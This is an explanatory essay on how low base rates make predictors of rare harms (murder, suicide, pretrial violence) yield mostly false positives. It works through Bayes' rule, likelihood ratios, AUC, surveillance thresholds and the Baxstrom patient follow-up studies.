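# Base rates and false positives when predicting rare harmful acts

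## Why a rare harm produces mostly false alarms

A judge deciding on bail estimates whether the defendant will attack someone before the trial. A psychiatrist estimates whether a patient will attempt suicide after leaving hospital, and an intelligence service tries to identify the few people who are planning an attack. All these acts are rare, and in almost any group nearly everyone will get through the year without committing one. Statisticians call the share of a population who will commit the act the *base rate*. When the base rate is very low, even a predictor that is right about 99 people in every 100 will be wrong about most of the people it flags as dangerous. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds whether the forecaster is a doctor, a questionnaire or a computer program.

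### A city of one million

Suppose a city has 1,000,000 inhabitants, and 100 of them will commit murder within the next year if nobody intervenes. The base rate is 0.01 per cent. The city runs a predictor over the whole population. A *flag* is a prediction that a person will commit the act, or is likely enough to commit it to justify action. This predictor flags 99 per cent of the future murderers and 1 per cent of everyone else.

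| | Will kill this year | Will not kill this year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The predictor's *sensitivity*, the share of future offenders it flags, is 99 out of 100 (left-hand column). Its *false positive rate*, the share of everyone else it flags, is 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1 per cent (middle column). Its *precision*, the share of flagged people who would have committed the act, is 99 out of 10,098, or a little under 1 per cent (top row). The other 9,999 flagged people are *false positives*, which means the city has flagged 101 people who would not have killed anyone that year for each future murderer it has flagged.

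The predictor produces mostly false alarms even though it is working properly, because it wrongly flags one per cent of a group about ten thousand times as large as the group of future murderers.

The flag is still useful. A flagged inhabitant is about 98 times as likely to kill this year as the average inhabitant, while an unflagged one has a chance of about one in a million. Police officers who had time to talk to 10,000 people would do far better with this list than with names drawn at random. But a person can be much likelier than average to kill and still be unlikely to do so. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years after they had filled in a depression questionnaire. Of those who reported no suicidal thoughts, 1 in 3,000 died by suicide, compared with 10 in 3,000 of those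 who reported such thoughts almost every day. Their risk was ten times as high, but 99.7 per cent of them did not die by suicide.

### What "99 per cent accurate" can mean

The city's predictor flags 99 per cent of future murderers, but only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are future murderers. Both percentages count the same 99 people, first as a share of the 100 who will kill and then as a share of the 10,098 on the list. A salesman could truthfully call the predictor 99 per cent accurate, meaning the first percentage, and a mayor might take this to mean that 99 per cent of the people flagged will kill, which is wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The salesman has given the probability of a flag given that someone will offend, and the mayor has heard the probability that someone will offend given a flag. These two conditional probabilities are equal only when the number of people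 flagged equals the number of future offenders, which almost never happens by itself when the act is rare.

Psychologists who worked with psychiatric patients brought the problem into the study of human behaviour. Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) described the limits on predicting an event as infrequent as suicide and pointed out that they apply to any other infrequent behaviour. The calculation is the same for murder. The next year, Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) extended the argument to psychological tests in general. Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues treating the sensitivity of a sign as if it were the chance that a patient who showed the sign had the condition.

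Many later experiments found people ignoring base rates, but most used hypothetical puzzles, and people who did take some account of base rates did so because the experimenter had supplied them. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) examined judgments closer to those made in a clinic. Its participants were trying to judge accurately and produced the base rates themselves. They still gave the two conditional probabilities the same value while giving the two base rates different values, which is inconsistent. It is like agreeing that the city has 10,098 flagged people and 100 future murderers, but insisting that murderers make up as large a share of the flagged people as flagged people do of the murderers.

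"Accuracy" also commonly means the share of all predictions that are correct. The city's predictor is right about 990,000 of 1,000,000 people, so it is 99 per cent accurate. A useless predictor that flags nobody would be 99.99 per cent accurate, because it would be wrong about the 100 murderers and right about the other 999,900 people.

Meehl and Rosen proposed a standard based on this comparison. A clinician who knows only how common a condition is can already make many correct decisions by always betting on the more common outcome. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than that bet does, and they complained that nobody could check most published tests against the standard because test developers "virtually never" reported base rates. A test can be valid, in the sense that it picks up future offenders far more often than other people, and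 still fail this standard. Using the predictor instead of flagging nobody corrects one error for every true positive and creates one for every false positive, so in the city it corrects 99 errors and creates 9,999. When the act is rare enough that flagging nobody is a better bet than flagging everyone, the predictor allows more correct decisions than that bet only if more than half of its flags are right.

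Alex Pokorny assessed 4,800 men on their first admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston and put 803 of them in a high-risk group. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 30 of the 803 died by suicide within five years, as did 37 of the other 3,997. The remaining 773 men in the high-risk group, or 96.3 per cent of it, were false positives. With the 37 missed suicides, Pokorny's rating scales misclassified 810 men, while a doctor who predicted that none of the men would kill himself would have been wrong about 67.

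Counting errors in this way gives each one the same weight, but hardly anyone thinks a missed death and a needless follow-up appointment are equally bad. Pokorny would have accepted missing half of the suicides if the test had produced no false positives, but he could not accept labelling up to a quarter of the patients to find the 1 to 5 per cent who would die. Nielssen and colleagues argue that any measure aimed at the high-risk group has to be mild enough to impose on the many who would never have needed it, and that if it is both mild and effective, it is hard to justify withholding it from everyone else. That argument is persuasive for Pokorny's patients, since more than half of the deaths occurred among the men he had not flagged. It is much weaker for the imaginary city, where an unflagged person's risk is one in a million and a measure for everybody would go almost entirely to people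 who don't need it.

### The base rate depends on the act, the population and the period

The base rate of 0.01 per cent is for murder among all the inhabitants of this city over one year. Changing the harm, the population or the period changes the base rate, and therefore the precision of the same predictor.

Suppose the city instead wants to find people who will drive drunk at least once this year, and 100,000 inhabitants will. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the predictor flags 99,000 of them and 9,000 people who won't. About 92 per cent of its flags are correct.

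If the city in the murder example runs the predictor only on the 5,000 inhabitants with a record of serious violence, and 50 of the 100 future murderers are among them, the base rate in this group is 1 per cent. The predictor flags about 50 future murderers and about 50 other people, so about half of its flags are right. However, the city misses the other 50 future murderers because it doesn't screen people without such a record. The calculation also assumes that the predictor works as well inside the group as it did outside, which is doubtful. If it relied partly on whether people had a violent record, that information is useless within a group where everyone has one.

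Suicide rates vary between groups at least as widely. *Followup of Neuropsychiatric Patients in Suicide Observation Status* (Eisenthal, Farberow and Shneidman) cites older studies that found about 1 suicide per 10,000 people in the general population, 1 to 3 per 1,000 psychiatric patients, and 1 to 4 per 100 people who had already attempted suicide. At those rates, a test with the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the city's predictor would have a precision of about 1 per cent in the general population, 9 to 23 per cent among psychiatric patients, and 50 to 80 per cent among past attempters. A manufacturer that tried the test only on past attempters could therefore report a much higher precision than a school would get from using it.

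The share of flags that are right also depends on how long a period the prediction covers. If 100 people in the city will kill this year, about 2 will kill this week. A predictor applied to this week alone, with the same error rates, flags those 2 and about 10,000 others, so only 1 flag in 5,000 is right. Over ten years, with 100 different murderers each year, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 murderers and 9,990 other people, so 9 per cent of its flags would be right.

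Teismann and colleagues calculated the same effect for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, whose doctors usually want to know the risk over the coming days. They combined published suicide rates after discharge with a sensitivity of 56 per cent and a false positive rate of 21 per cent, taken from a meta-analysis of risk assessments. This gives about 77 false positives for each suicide correctly predicted over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. These ratios come from a model rather than observed predictions, and the daily suicide rate is a rough estimate based on the first week. The model also uses the same error rates for every period, although the meta-analysis followed patients for more than five years on average. A shorter period lowers the base rate, and only better information can offset that. A forecaster who knows, for example, that a patient bought a gun yesterday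 might identify the patients at risk much more accurately over a day than over a year.

A lower base rate can cancel out an improvement in prediction. Decades after Pokorny's study, Kessler and colleagues applied machine learning to detailed US Army personnel records to predict suicide in the year after soldiers left military psychiatric hospitals. Their method separated high-risk from low-risk people far better than Pokorny's had. Nielssen and colleagues report a 22-fold risk in the flagged group, against roughly fourfold in Houston. Yet only 1.3 per cent of the flagged soldiers died by suicide, compared with 3.7 per cent of Pokorny's high-risk patients. The base rate was about ten times lower among the soldiers, at roughly 0.13 per cent over one year, against about 1.4 per cent over five years for all the men in Houston.

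A clinician can still recognise that a patient is in danger, even though the low base rate limits predictions that a particular patient will die by suicide. *The Prediction of Suicide* (1984) describes the statistics of rare events as an "inexorable constraint" on profiles of future suicides, but it also maintains that doctors can identify people at increased risk and treat them.

### Not this year, or not ever

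The 9,999 false positives are people who would not have killed anyone within the year. Some of them might kill later, and the table doesn't show how many. Suppose that 100 different inhabitants commit murder in each of the following forty years, 4,000 people in all, ignoring births, deaths and migration. If the predictor responds only to signs of an act in the near future, it flags these later murderers no more often than anyone else, and about 40 of them are among the 9,999. If it responds to some lasting disposition, it might flag all 4,000, but the other 5,999 false positives would still never kill anybody.

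If the city locks up a man for one year and he would have killed in the sixth year, it can't claim to have prevented a murder during the year it held him. It prevents the later murder only if the detention changes him or continues. Someone who defends the detention by saying that he was dangerous all along has replaced a one-year forecast with a lifelong one, which has a different base rate and needs its own evidence.

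All these examples assume a predictor about as accurate as a very good medical test. A superintelligent forecaster, a hypothetical AI that could predict people's behaviour far better than any human or present system and act on its predictions, might wrongly flag far fewer than 1 per cent of innocent people. It would still have to find 100 people among 1,000,000. How low would its error rate among the other 999,900 have to be for it to act on its flags without burdening many innocent people? Is human behaviour regular enough for any forecaster to reach that rate?

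## The accuracy needed to make most flags correct

The predictor in the example city correctly flags 99 of the 100 people who will commit murder this year. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag only 11 (one ninth of 99) of the other 999,900 inhabitants. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 91,000. The same calculation works for any base rate and is simplest with odds instead of probabilities.

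### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The odds that a randomly chosen inhabitant of the city will kill this year are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999.

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. In a population of *N* people, the predictor flags *N* × *b* × *s* future offenders and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* other people. Dividing the number of flagged offenders by the number of other flagged people gives the odds that a flagged person will offend, and *N* cancels out:

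odds after a flag = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*s* / *f*]

The term *b* / (1 − *b*) is the odds before the flag, and *s* / *f* is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times as likely a flag is for a future offender as for anyone else. The equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, written in terms of odds.

The city's predictor has a likelihood ratio of 99 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 99. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9,999 by 99 gives 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is the ratio of future murderers to false positives on the city's list.

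### The smallest likelihood ratio that will do

A precision of *a* is the same as odds of *a* / (1 − *a*) that a flagged person will offend. Putting this into Bayes' rule and solving for the likelihood ratio gives the least that a predictor needs:

likelihood ratio ≥ [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*]

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this inequality to the tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial. The mathematics is standard in epidemiology. It doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it applies equally to a points system, a neural network and a judge's intuition.

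| Base rate | Ratio needed for 50 per cent precision | For 90 per cent | For 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 89,991 | 989,901 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 8,999,991 | 98,999,901 |

At the city's base rate of 1 in 10,000, 90 per cent precision requires a likelihood ratio of about 90,000, roughly 900 times the predictor's current ratio. Nearly all of that improvement has to come from lowering the false positive rate, because raising sensitivity to 100 per cent by finding the one murderer the predictor misses would only increase the ratio from 99 to 100. A predictor that found just half of the murderers could reach 90 per cent precision if it wrongly flagged no more than five people.

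Operators of screening systems often have good reason to accept more false alarms. In *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, Mossman (2000) imagined an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9 per cent of armed passengers and 10 per cent of unarmed ones. If 1 passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, about 99 per cent of the alarms are false. If one armed passenger got through, technicians might turn up the sensitivity until the detector caught practically everyone with a weapon but also sounded for 20 per cent of unarmed passengers. There would then be about 200 false alarms for each weapon found, twice as many as before. Mossman thought this a sensible adjustment for an airport, where a false alarm is a minor inconvenience, but it would be much harder to defend if the alarm sent people to prison.

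The number of false positives a city can have at a given precision depends on how many offenders it finds, not on how many innocent people live there. At 90 per cent precision, it can wrongly flag one person for every nine offenders it finds. If the city grew to ten million people and still had 100 future murderers, it could still wrongly flag only 11 people, so its false positive rate would have to be ten times lower than before.

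The inequality also gives the lowest base rate at which a predictor is accurate enough. If a predictor has a likelihood ratio of 99, nine in ten of its flags are correct in a group where about 1 person in 12 will offend. For American defendants, Pollanen puts the base rate of arrest for a violent felony before trial at 2 to 5 per cent in most places. At 3 per cent, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be correct, and he estimates that existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6. Re-arrest for any offence is much more common, and at a base rate of 25 per cent a ratio of 3 is enough for half of the flags to be correct.

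These base rates come from defendants whom judges chose to release, so they may understate how dangerous the whole group is. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection to his analysis. He answers that doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 per cent would only halve the required ratio, to about 16.

Much larger ratios exist in forensic science. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, puts the probability that an innocent person's DNA profile matches a sample by coincidence at around one in a trillion or less. If one person in a city of a million left the sample, a match raises the odds that a particular resident left it from about 1 to a million to about a million to 1. This calculation leaves out laboratory mistakes, which are far more likely than a coincidental match. DNA testing also works by comparing a person with a sample left during a past act,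 and someone forecasting a future act has no such sample.

### What AUC leaves out

Developers of risk tools usually report a different measure of accuracy, the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Most tools give each person a score and flag those who score above a chosen cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes both the sensitivity and the false positive rate, and the curve plots these pairs of values. The AUC equals the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen future offender a higher score than a randomly chosen other person. It is 0.5 for a tool that guesses and 1 for a tool that ranks every future offender above everyone else.

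The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show the effect of a low one. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer demonstrated this in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) with artificial scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases. They then lowered the base rate from 50 per cent to 1 per cent by repeating each negative case 99 times. The AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, a summary of precision across all cut-offs, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

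Mossman imagined a nearly infallible test of future violence, with an AUC of 0.99 and a cut-off at which it flags 95 per cent of violent patients and 5 per cent of the rest. In a group of 320 psychiatric inpatients, a quarter of whom will become violent, the test would flag 88 people, and 76 of them (86 per cent) would become violent. In the example city, the same test with the same cut-off would flag 95 future murderers and 49,995 other people, so only 0.2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

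A stricter cut-off would help, but it is hard to tell from the AUC how much. An AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1 per cent of the people who won't kill score higher than a future murderer, and in the city that is about 10,000 people. Precision depends on the very top of the ranking, which has little effect on the AUC. In *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, a paper on why top-rated securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis, Pollanen (2026) calculated likelihood ratios for strict cut-offs, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.99, the ratio is 579 at a cut-off that wrongly flags 1 person in 1,000, and 3,339 at one that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. In the city, those ratios would give precisions of about 5 and 25 per cent.

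On the same assumption, the city could reach 90 per cent precision with this test by raising the cut-off until it flagged about seven people. Six of them would be among the city's 100 future murderers, and the test would miss the other 94.

If the scores were distributed differently, a test with a much lower AUC might do better. Suppose a test gives the top score only to 20 of the 100 murderers and scores everyone else at random. Its AUC is only 0.6, which most researchers would call poor, but the city could detain those 20 people without detaining anyone innocent.

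Some researchers conclude that the AUC is misleading for rare events and prefer measures built on precision. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common claim that the AUC is "optimistic" when few cases are positive, since its meaning is the same at every base rate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly argues that precision-based measures have lower values because they measure something else. Both papers are right about what the AUC means. A hospital that wants to call its highest-risk patients first has good reason to care how well a tool ranks people, but a court deciding whether to detain somebody needs the sensitivity and false positive rate at the cut-off it will use, and the base rate among the people it judges.

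### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

Suppose the city's predictor had given each of the 10,098 people it flagged an 80 per cent chance of killing. Only 99 of them will kill, so the city's statisticians correct the score to 1 per cent. This correction, called *recalibration*, makes the scores match the actual rate of killing. But the same people still have the highest score, and 9,999 of them will not kill anyone. If the city still flags only people above 50 per cent, it will now flag no one, and if it lowers the cut-off to match the new scores, it will flag the same 10,098 people again.

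In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen proves that rescaling scores can't change the sensitivity, the false positive rate or their ratio if it keeps people in the same order, because the same people are above a given cut-off before and after. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 5,000 cases and three versions of the same scores, one well calibrated, one too cautious and one too extreme. All three had an AUC of 0.825 and, with a cut-off of 50 per cent, classified about 76.9 per cent of cases correctly.

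Rescaling the scores separately for men and women could change people's ranking, because a man and a woman who had the same score might get different ones. This could improve the predictions, but only because it adds a person's sex as evidence.

Better processing of the same data also has a limit. Suppose the city's inhabitants are grouped so that everyone in a group has an identical file. Each kind of file then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among future murderers than among everyone else. In his paper on credit ratings, Pollanen proves that the likelihood ratio of any flag is an average of the ratios for the kinds of file it covers, so it cannot exceed the highest of these ratios. If the highest is 1,000, no program that uses only these files can have a precision above about 9 per cent in the city.

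The proof assumes that even the most incriminating file sometimes belongs to a person who won't kill. If some combination of facts occurred only among future murderers, there would be no limit. Whether such a combination exists depends on how people behave, and mathematics can't settle that. The limit also applies only to a fixed set of files, and a city that collects more information may raise it.

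### Adding up clues

Under Bayes' rule, independent clues can raise the odds quickly because each multiplies them by its own likelihood ratio. Suppose five such clues are each ten times as common among future murderers as among other people. A person who shows all five has a combined ratio of 100,000. His odds of killing, initially 1 to 9,999, become about 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent.

Few murderers will show all five clues. If each clue appears in half of the murderers and 5 per cent of everyone else, about 3 of the 100 murderers will show all five, and the expected number of innocent people in the city who do is less than one. About 16 murderers and 30 other people will show exactly four. The missing clue lowers the probability that a person in this group will kill, to only 34 per cent.

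Independent clues with fewer misses can raise precision much more. If the city had a second predictor as accurate as its present one, with independent errors, and flagged only the people on both lists, it would catch 98 of the murderers and wrongly flag about 100 other people. With a third such predictor, it would catch 97 and wrongly flag about one. Combining the three would therefore raise precision from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

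Clues are independent here if, among future murderers, people who show one clue are no more or less likely to show another, and the same is true among everyone else. Clues about people are rarely independent. A man who has bought a gun is more likely than other men to visit a shooting range, own ammunition and read about firearms, whether or not he plans to kill anyone. Running the same program three times on the same files provides no more evidence than running it once. The ratio for each further clue should therefore be calculated only among people who already show the earlier ones. If the gun purchase has a ratio of 10 and each of four related clues multiplies it by only 2, the combined ratio is 160 and the probability of murder is below 2 per cent.

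Statisticians have a rough correction for data that overlap in this way. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of 600 recordings of brain activity, 20 from each of 30 people. If the correlation between recordings of the same person is 0.6, the 600 recordings contain about as much information as 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.6) ≈ 48 independent ones. In his work on surveillance, Pollanen applies a similar correction to a year of daily observations of one person. If behaviour on one day remains correlated with behaviour over about the next month, the 365 observations contain about as much information as six independent ones. He describes these corrections as heuristic, and they don't directly give a likelihood ratio, but they show that many more observations of a person can add little information.

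The value of a clue also depends on how many innocent people show it. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen gives an example of two groups, in each of which 3 per cent of people will commit violence. A tool counts ten correlated risk markers, such as previous arrests, and flags people who have enough of them. Future offenders are equally likely to have each marker in both groups. Among everyone else, each marker appears in 15 per cent of people in the lightly policed group and 35 per cent in the heavily policed group, because police record more there. The likelihood ratio is therefore 57 in the lightly policed group, where 64 per cent of flagged people will commit violence, and 4 in the heavily policed group, where only 11 per cent will.

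Heavier policing might also add markers to the records of future offenders, which would make them easier to find. When Pollanen allowed for a modest effect of this kind, the gap in precision narrowed from about sixfold to about fivefold. The model is stylised, and the sizes of these gaps depend on the numbers he chose, but it shows why an arrest record can be strong evidence in one neighbourhood and weak in another.

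### Searching through many indicators

With enough data about everyone, innocent people will match some signs of suspicion by chance. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as visits to particular places or unusual payments. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

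The system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of its 1,000 indicators. An innocent person matches five on average and has about a 0.0226 per cent chance of matching 15 or more, so a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators, chosen in advance, is far smaller, at about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But the system accepts any 15, and there are about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways to choose them.

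If all 100 future murderers in the example city also matched 15 or more indicators, about 31 per cent of the alerts would be right. This predictor would be far better than the city's current one, but its alerts would still be wrong more than twice as often as right.

Pollanen argues that adjusting the threshold can't rescue such systems once they grow past a critical size, but his own model suggests a more limited conclusion. Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 18 would reduce the false alerts from about 226 to about 5. If the murderers still matched that many indicators, about 95 per cent of the alerts would be correct. But some murderers might match only 15, and the city would miss them. Pollanen accepts that precision approaches 100 per cent as the threshold rises, and that the system eventually flags hardly anyone.

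His warning applies more strongly to systems that keep adding indicators without raising the threshold. If the number of indicators doubled to 2,000 and the city still flagged anyone with at least 15 matches, an innocent person would match ten on average. The city would then flag about 8 per cent of innocent people, or more than 80,000.

The calculation also assumes that matches are independent. But someone who lives beside a street where many crimes happen will match dozens of location indicators at once, so very high counts are more common among innocent people than the model predicts. Pollanen did not test his predictions on an operating surveillance system, partly because such data are usually secret.

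### Screening the same people every day

A system that monitors people continuously can make a new mistake about each of them every day. Suppose its false positive rate is one in a million per day, which is ten thousand times lower than the city predictor's rate for a whole year. In a city of a million people, it makes about one false flag a day, or 365 a year. If it also catches all 100 of that year's murderers, 21.5 per cent of its 465 flags are correct.

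To reach 90 per cent precision with perfect sensitivity, the system could make only 11 false flags a year, which requires a daily false positive rate of about one in 33 million. If it checked people more often, the rate per check would have to be even lower. If it checked everyone hourly with a false positive rate of one in a million per check, it would make about 8,760 false flags a year, and only about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct.

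These figures assume that each day's errors are independent, so almost every false flag falls on a different person. If the errors come from something lasting about a person, such as an odd hobby, the system may flag the same person 365 times. The city would then have burdened only one innocent person, though perhaps heavily. A manufacturer that reports a daily error rate should therefore also report how many different people the system wrongly flags in a year.

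### When the forecast is a probability

A forecaster can give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A good forecaster's probabilities would be *calibrated*, meaning that 20 per cent of the people given a probability of 20 per cent go on to act. Calibration makes it possible to calculate the number of false positives without knowing the sensitivity or the likelihood ratio.

If a person has probability *p* of committing the harm, the probability that he would not have committed it is 1 − *p*. Adding up 1 − *p* over everyone the city flags gives the expected number of innocent people among them. Dividing by the number of people flagged gives their expected share:

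expected innocent share = 1 − average probability of the people flagged

The expected share of correct flags is the average probability among the people flagged, which can be well above the cut-off. Suppose a city flags everyone with a probability above 50 per cent, and finds 100 people at 95 per cent and 300 at 60 per cent. The average is about 69 per cent, so the city should expect 125 of the 400 to be innocent.

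The identity holds for people the city selects by their forecasts alone. If police detained only the flagged people from one neighbourhood, and the forecaster had overlooked something about that neighbourhood, the share of innocent people among those detained could be higher or lower than the identity implies.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster that gave every inhabitant of the example city a 0.01 per cent chance of committing murder would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who is more likely to do so. A more informative forecaster spreads its probabilities towards 0 and 100 per cent while keeping them calibrated.

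Suppose a country's forecaster gives each of 10,000 people a 20 per cent chance of committing a serious attack. If the country detains them all, it should expect to hold about 2,000 people who would have committed an attack and 8,000 who would not. It would have to detain five people to prevent one attack, even if detention always worked. Pollanen calls this the *number needed to detain*, which equals one divided by the precision.

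New information might divide the 10,000 into 1,000 people with a 92 per cent chance and 9,000 with a 12 per cent chance. Detaining only the 1,000 would prevent about 920 attacks and burden about 80 innocent people, while the other 9,000 would commit about 1,080 attacks. But if the 20 per cent already reflects everything anyone could find out beforehand, no forecaster can make that division. The country must then either detain about 8,000 innocent people or leave about 2,000 future attackers free.

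## What happened when people judged dangerous were released anyway

If the example city locks up all 10,098 people on its list, none of them will kill anyone outside prison that year, so nobody can use their records to tell the 99 who would have killed from the 9,999 who wouldn't have. A detained man can't point to a peaceful year spent free to prove the prediction wrong, and officials can always say he was peaceful because they detained him. Treatment hides mistakes in the same way. If a psychiatrist admits a patient who seems suicidal and he survives, she can't tell whether she saved his life or he would have lived anyway.

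Mistaken releases are much easier to see than needless detentions. When a court frees someone who then kills, there is a victim, a trial and probably a newspaper story. Officials therefore hear about many of the people they should have held but almost none of those they held needlessly, which gives them a reason to detain more people.

If the city knew it would have had 100 murderers without the detentions, and it had only one, it could still conclude that about 99 of its 10,098 prisoners would have killed, though not which ones. But real crime rates rise and fall for many reasons, so a court that detains a few hundred people a year is unlikely to see its own effect in them.

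### Outcomes exist only for people who go free

To build or test a predictor, researchers need recorded outcomes, such as new arrests. These outcomes, called labels, exist only for people whom a judge or doctor released, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a court releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and detains the other 200. Before their trials, police arrest 24 of the released defendants for violence, or 3 per cent. If none of the detained defendants would have been arrested for violence if released, the base rate for all 1,000 is 2.4 per cent. If all of them would have been, it is 22.4 per cent. Researchers cannot tell from the court's records where in this range the true rate lies.

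These gaps can make a predictor look worse than it is. If a tool flags men who have threatened their partners, a judge might detain most of them and release only a few whose partners have moved abroad. Hardly any of the released men would attack their partners, so threats would look like a weak sign of violence, and a program trained on the records would give them no weight. The gaps could also make the tool look better than it is. If flagged men who can afford bail are more violent than those who can't, the court will see how only the more violent group behaves after release.

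The most direct way to test these predictions is to release some flagged people at random and see what they do. If the city released 500 people from its list, about five would kill someone within the year, and the city would learn that its precision was about 1 per cent. Few governments would accept those deaths for the sake of an experiment, and anyone checking a superintelligent forecaster would have the same problem. Much of the existing evidence comes instead from releases that courts ordered on legal grounds.

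### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a short sentence for assault when New York moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners. His sentence ran out in December 1961, but psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital, and the state kept him at Dannemora. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by holding him without the jury trial and judicial review that its mental health law provided.

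The state then had to move 967 patients from Dannemora and another secure hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals. The civil hospitals prepared for violence by setting up secure wards and offering their staff judo training, as the court psychiatrist Rappeport recalled in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*.

Four years later, researchers at the state's Department of Mental Hygiene began tracing the patients. In *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, Steadman treated the psychiatrists' view that these people were unfit for civil hospitals as an implicit prediction that they were dangerous. His team coded the records of 246 patients, made up of all 47 women and about a fifth of the 920 men. The civil hospitals released 121 of them at some point, who spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. The team also reanalysed the records of 98 released patients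 to count acts of violence directly.

| Outcome between 1966 and 1970 | Patients followed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to a hospital for the criminally insane | 967 | 2.7% |
| Any recorded assault, in hospital or outside | 246 | 20% |
| Arrested for any offence after release | 121 | 17% |
| Convicted of any offence after release | 121 | 7% |
| Violent after release, whether or not arrested | 98 | 14% |

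On each of these measures, most of the patients were false positives. An earlier report, *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), has similar results. After four years, about half of the patients were still in civil hospitals and 14 per cent had died, but only 3 per cent were in a correctional facility or a hospital for the criminally insane.

Arrests are a poor measure of violence. About half of the released patients' convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy, which have little to do with the danger psychiatrists had feared. The reanalysis counted only violence against people, such as homicide, rape, robbery and assault, and found 14 violent patients among the 98. Police had arrested seven of them, and the other seven had gone back to hospital for similar behaviour, so arrest records alone would have missed half of the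 violent patients.

Some violence probably reached neither the police nor a hospital. But for most of the 98 patients to have been violent, violence by at least 36 patients besides the 14 identified would have to have gone unrecorded. Further attacks by the same 14 would not change the number of false positives.

The released patients were also a selected group, because civil hospitals chose whom to let out. Steadman found little sign that doctors had kept all the aggressive patients inside, which would have explained the low rate of violence outside. Patients with a record of assault in the civil hospitals left almost as often as the others, and release depended more on whether a patient had someone outside willing to take them in. Hospitals were slower to release assaultive patients again after a readmission, which would have reduced violence outside somewhat.

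To test the psychiatrists' judgment, Steadman compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 others whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Over four years, 6 per cent of the approved patients had a recorded assault, compared with 20 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. Among those released, police arrested 12 per cent of the approved patients and 17 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. The approved men were ten years older on average, at 58, and the women 13 years older, so age may account for part of these gaps. The psychiatrists had probably identified a more dangerous group than average, but about four in five people in it had no recorded assault.

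Steadman called this strong conservatism and observed that the public and legislators often demand it. When the director of Matteawan suggested that Steadman must think the secure hospitals should close, Steadman replied that he had not meant to imply that.

His team also looked for facts that could have identified the violent patients in advance. Age and criminal history worked best. Of the 98 released patients, 36 were under 50 and had a relatively serious criminal record, and 11 of these were violent. Only 3 of the other 62 were. If New York had kept the 36 in hospital, it would have prevented violence by 11 of the 14 violent patients but needlessly held 25 people. This rule makes 28 errors, twice as many as predicting that nobody would be violent, so it fails the standard that Meehl and Rosen proposed in 1955. It would probably do worse on new patients, because the researchers chose its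 cut-offs after seeing how these patients behaved.

### Whether the predictions were wrong or only old

The Baxstrom patients had an average age of 47 and had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane. Rappeport accepted that the psychiatrists had overrated how dangerous the patients were by 1966, but argued that their predictions may have been out of date. He pointed to evidence that all the patients had once committed some kind of dangerous assault. He suggested that the predictions might have been more realistic if the patients had spent four years in hospital instead of fourteen.

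This is a good reason not to apply the results to young defendants. Steadman made the same point, noting that the defendants in his next study were 30 on average. Even among the Baxstrom patients, the 26 who went back to secure hospitals were 33 on average when they were transferred. But Rappeport's argument doesn't justify what New York was doing in 1966. The state was still holding these people on the ground that they were dangerous, and if the danger had faded with age, it should have updated its forecast.

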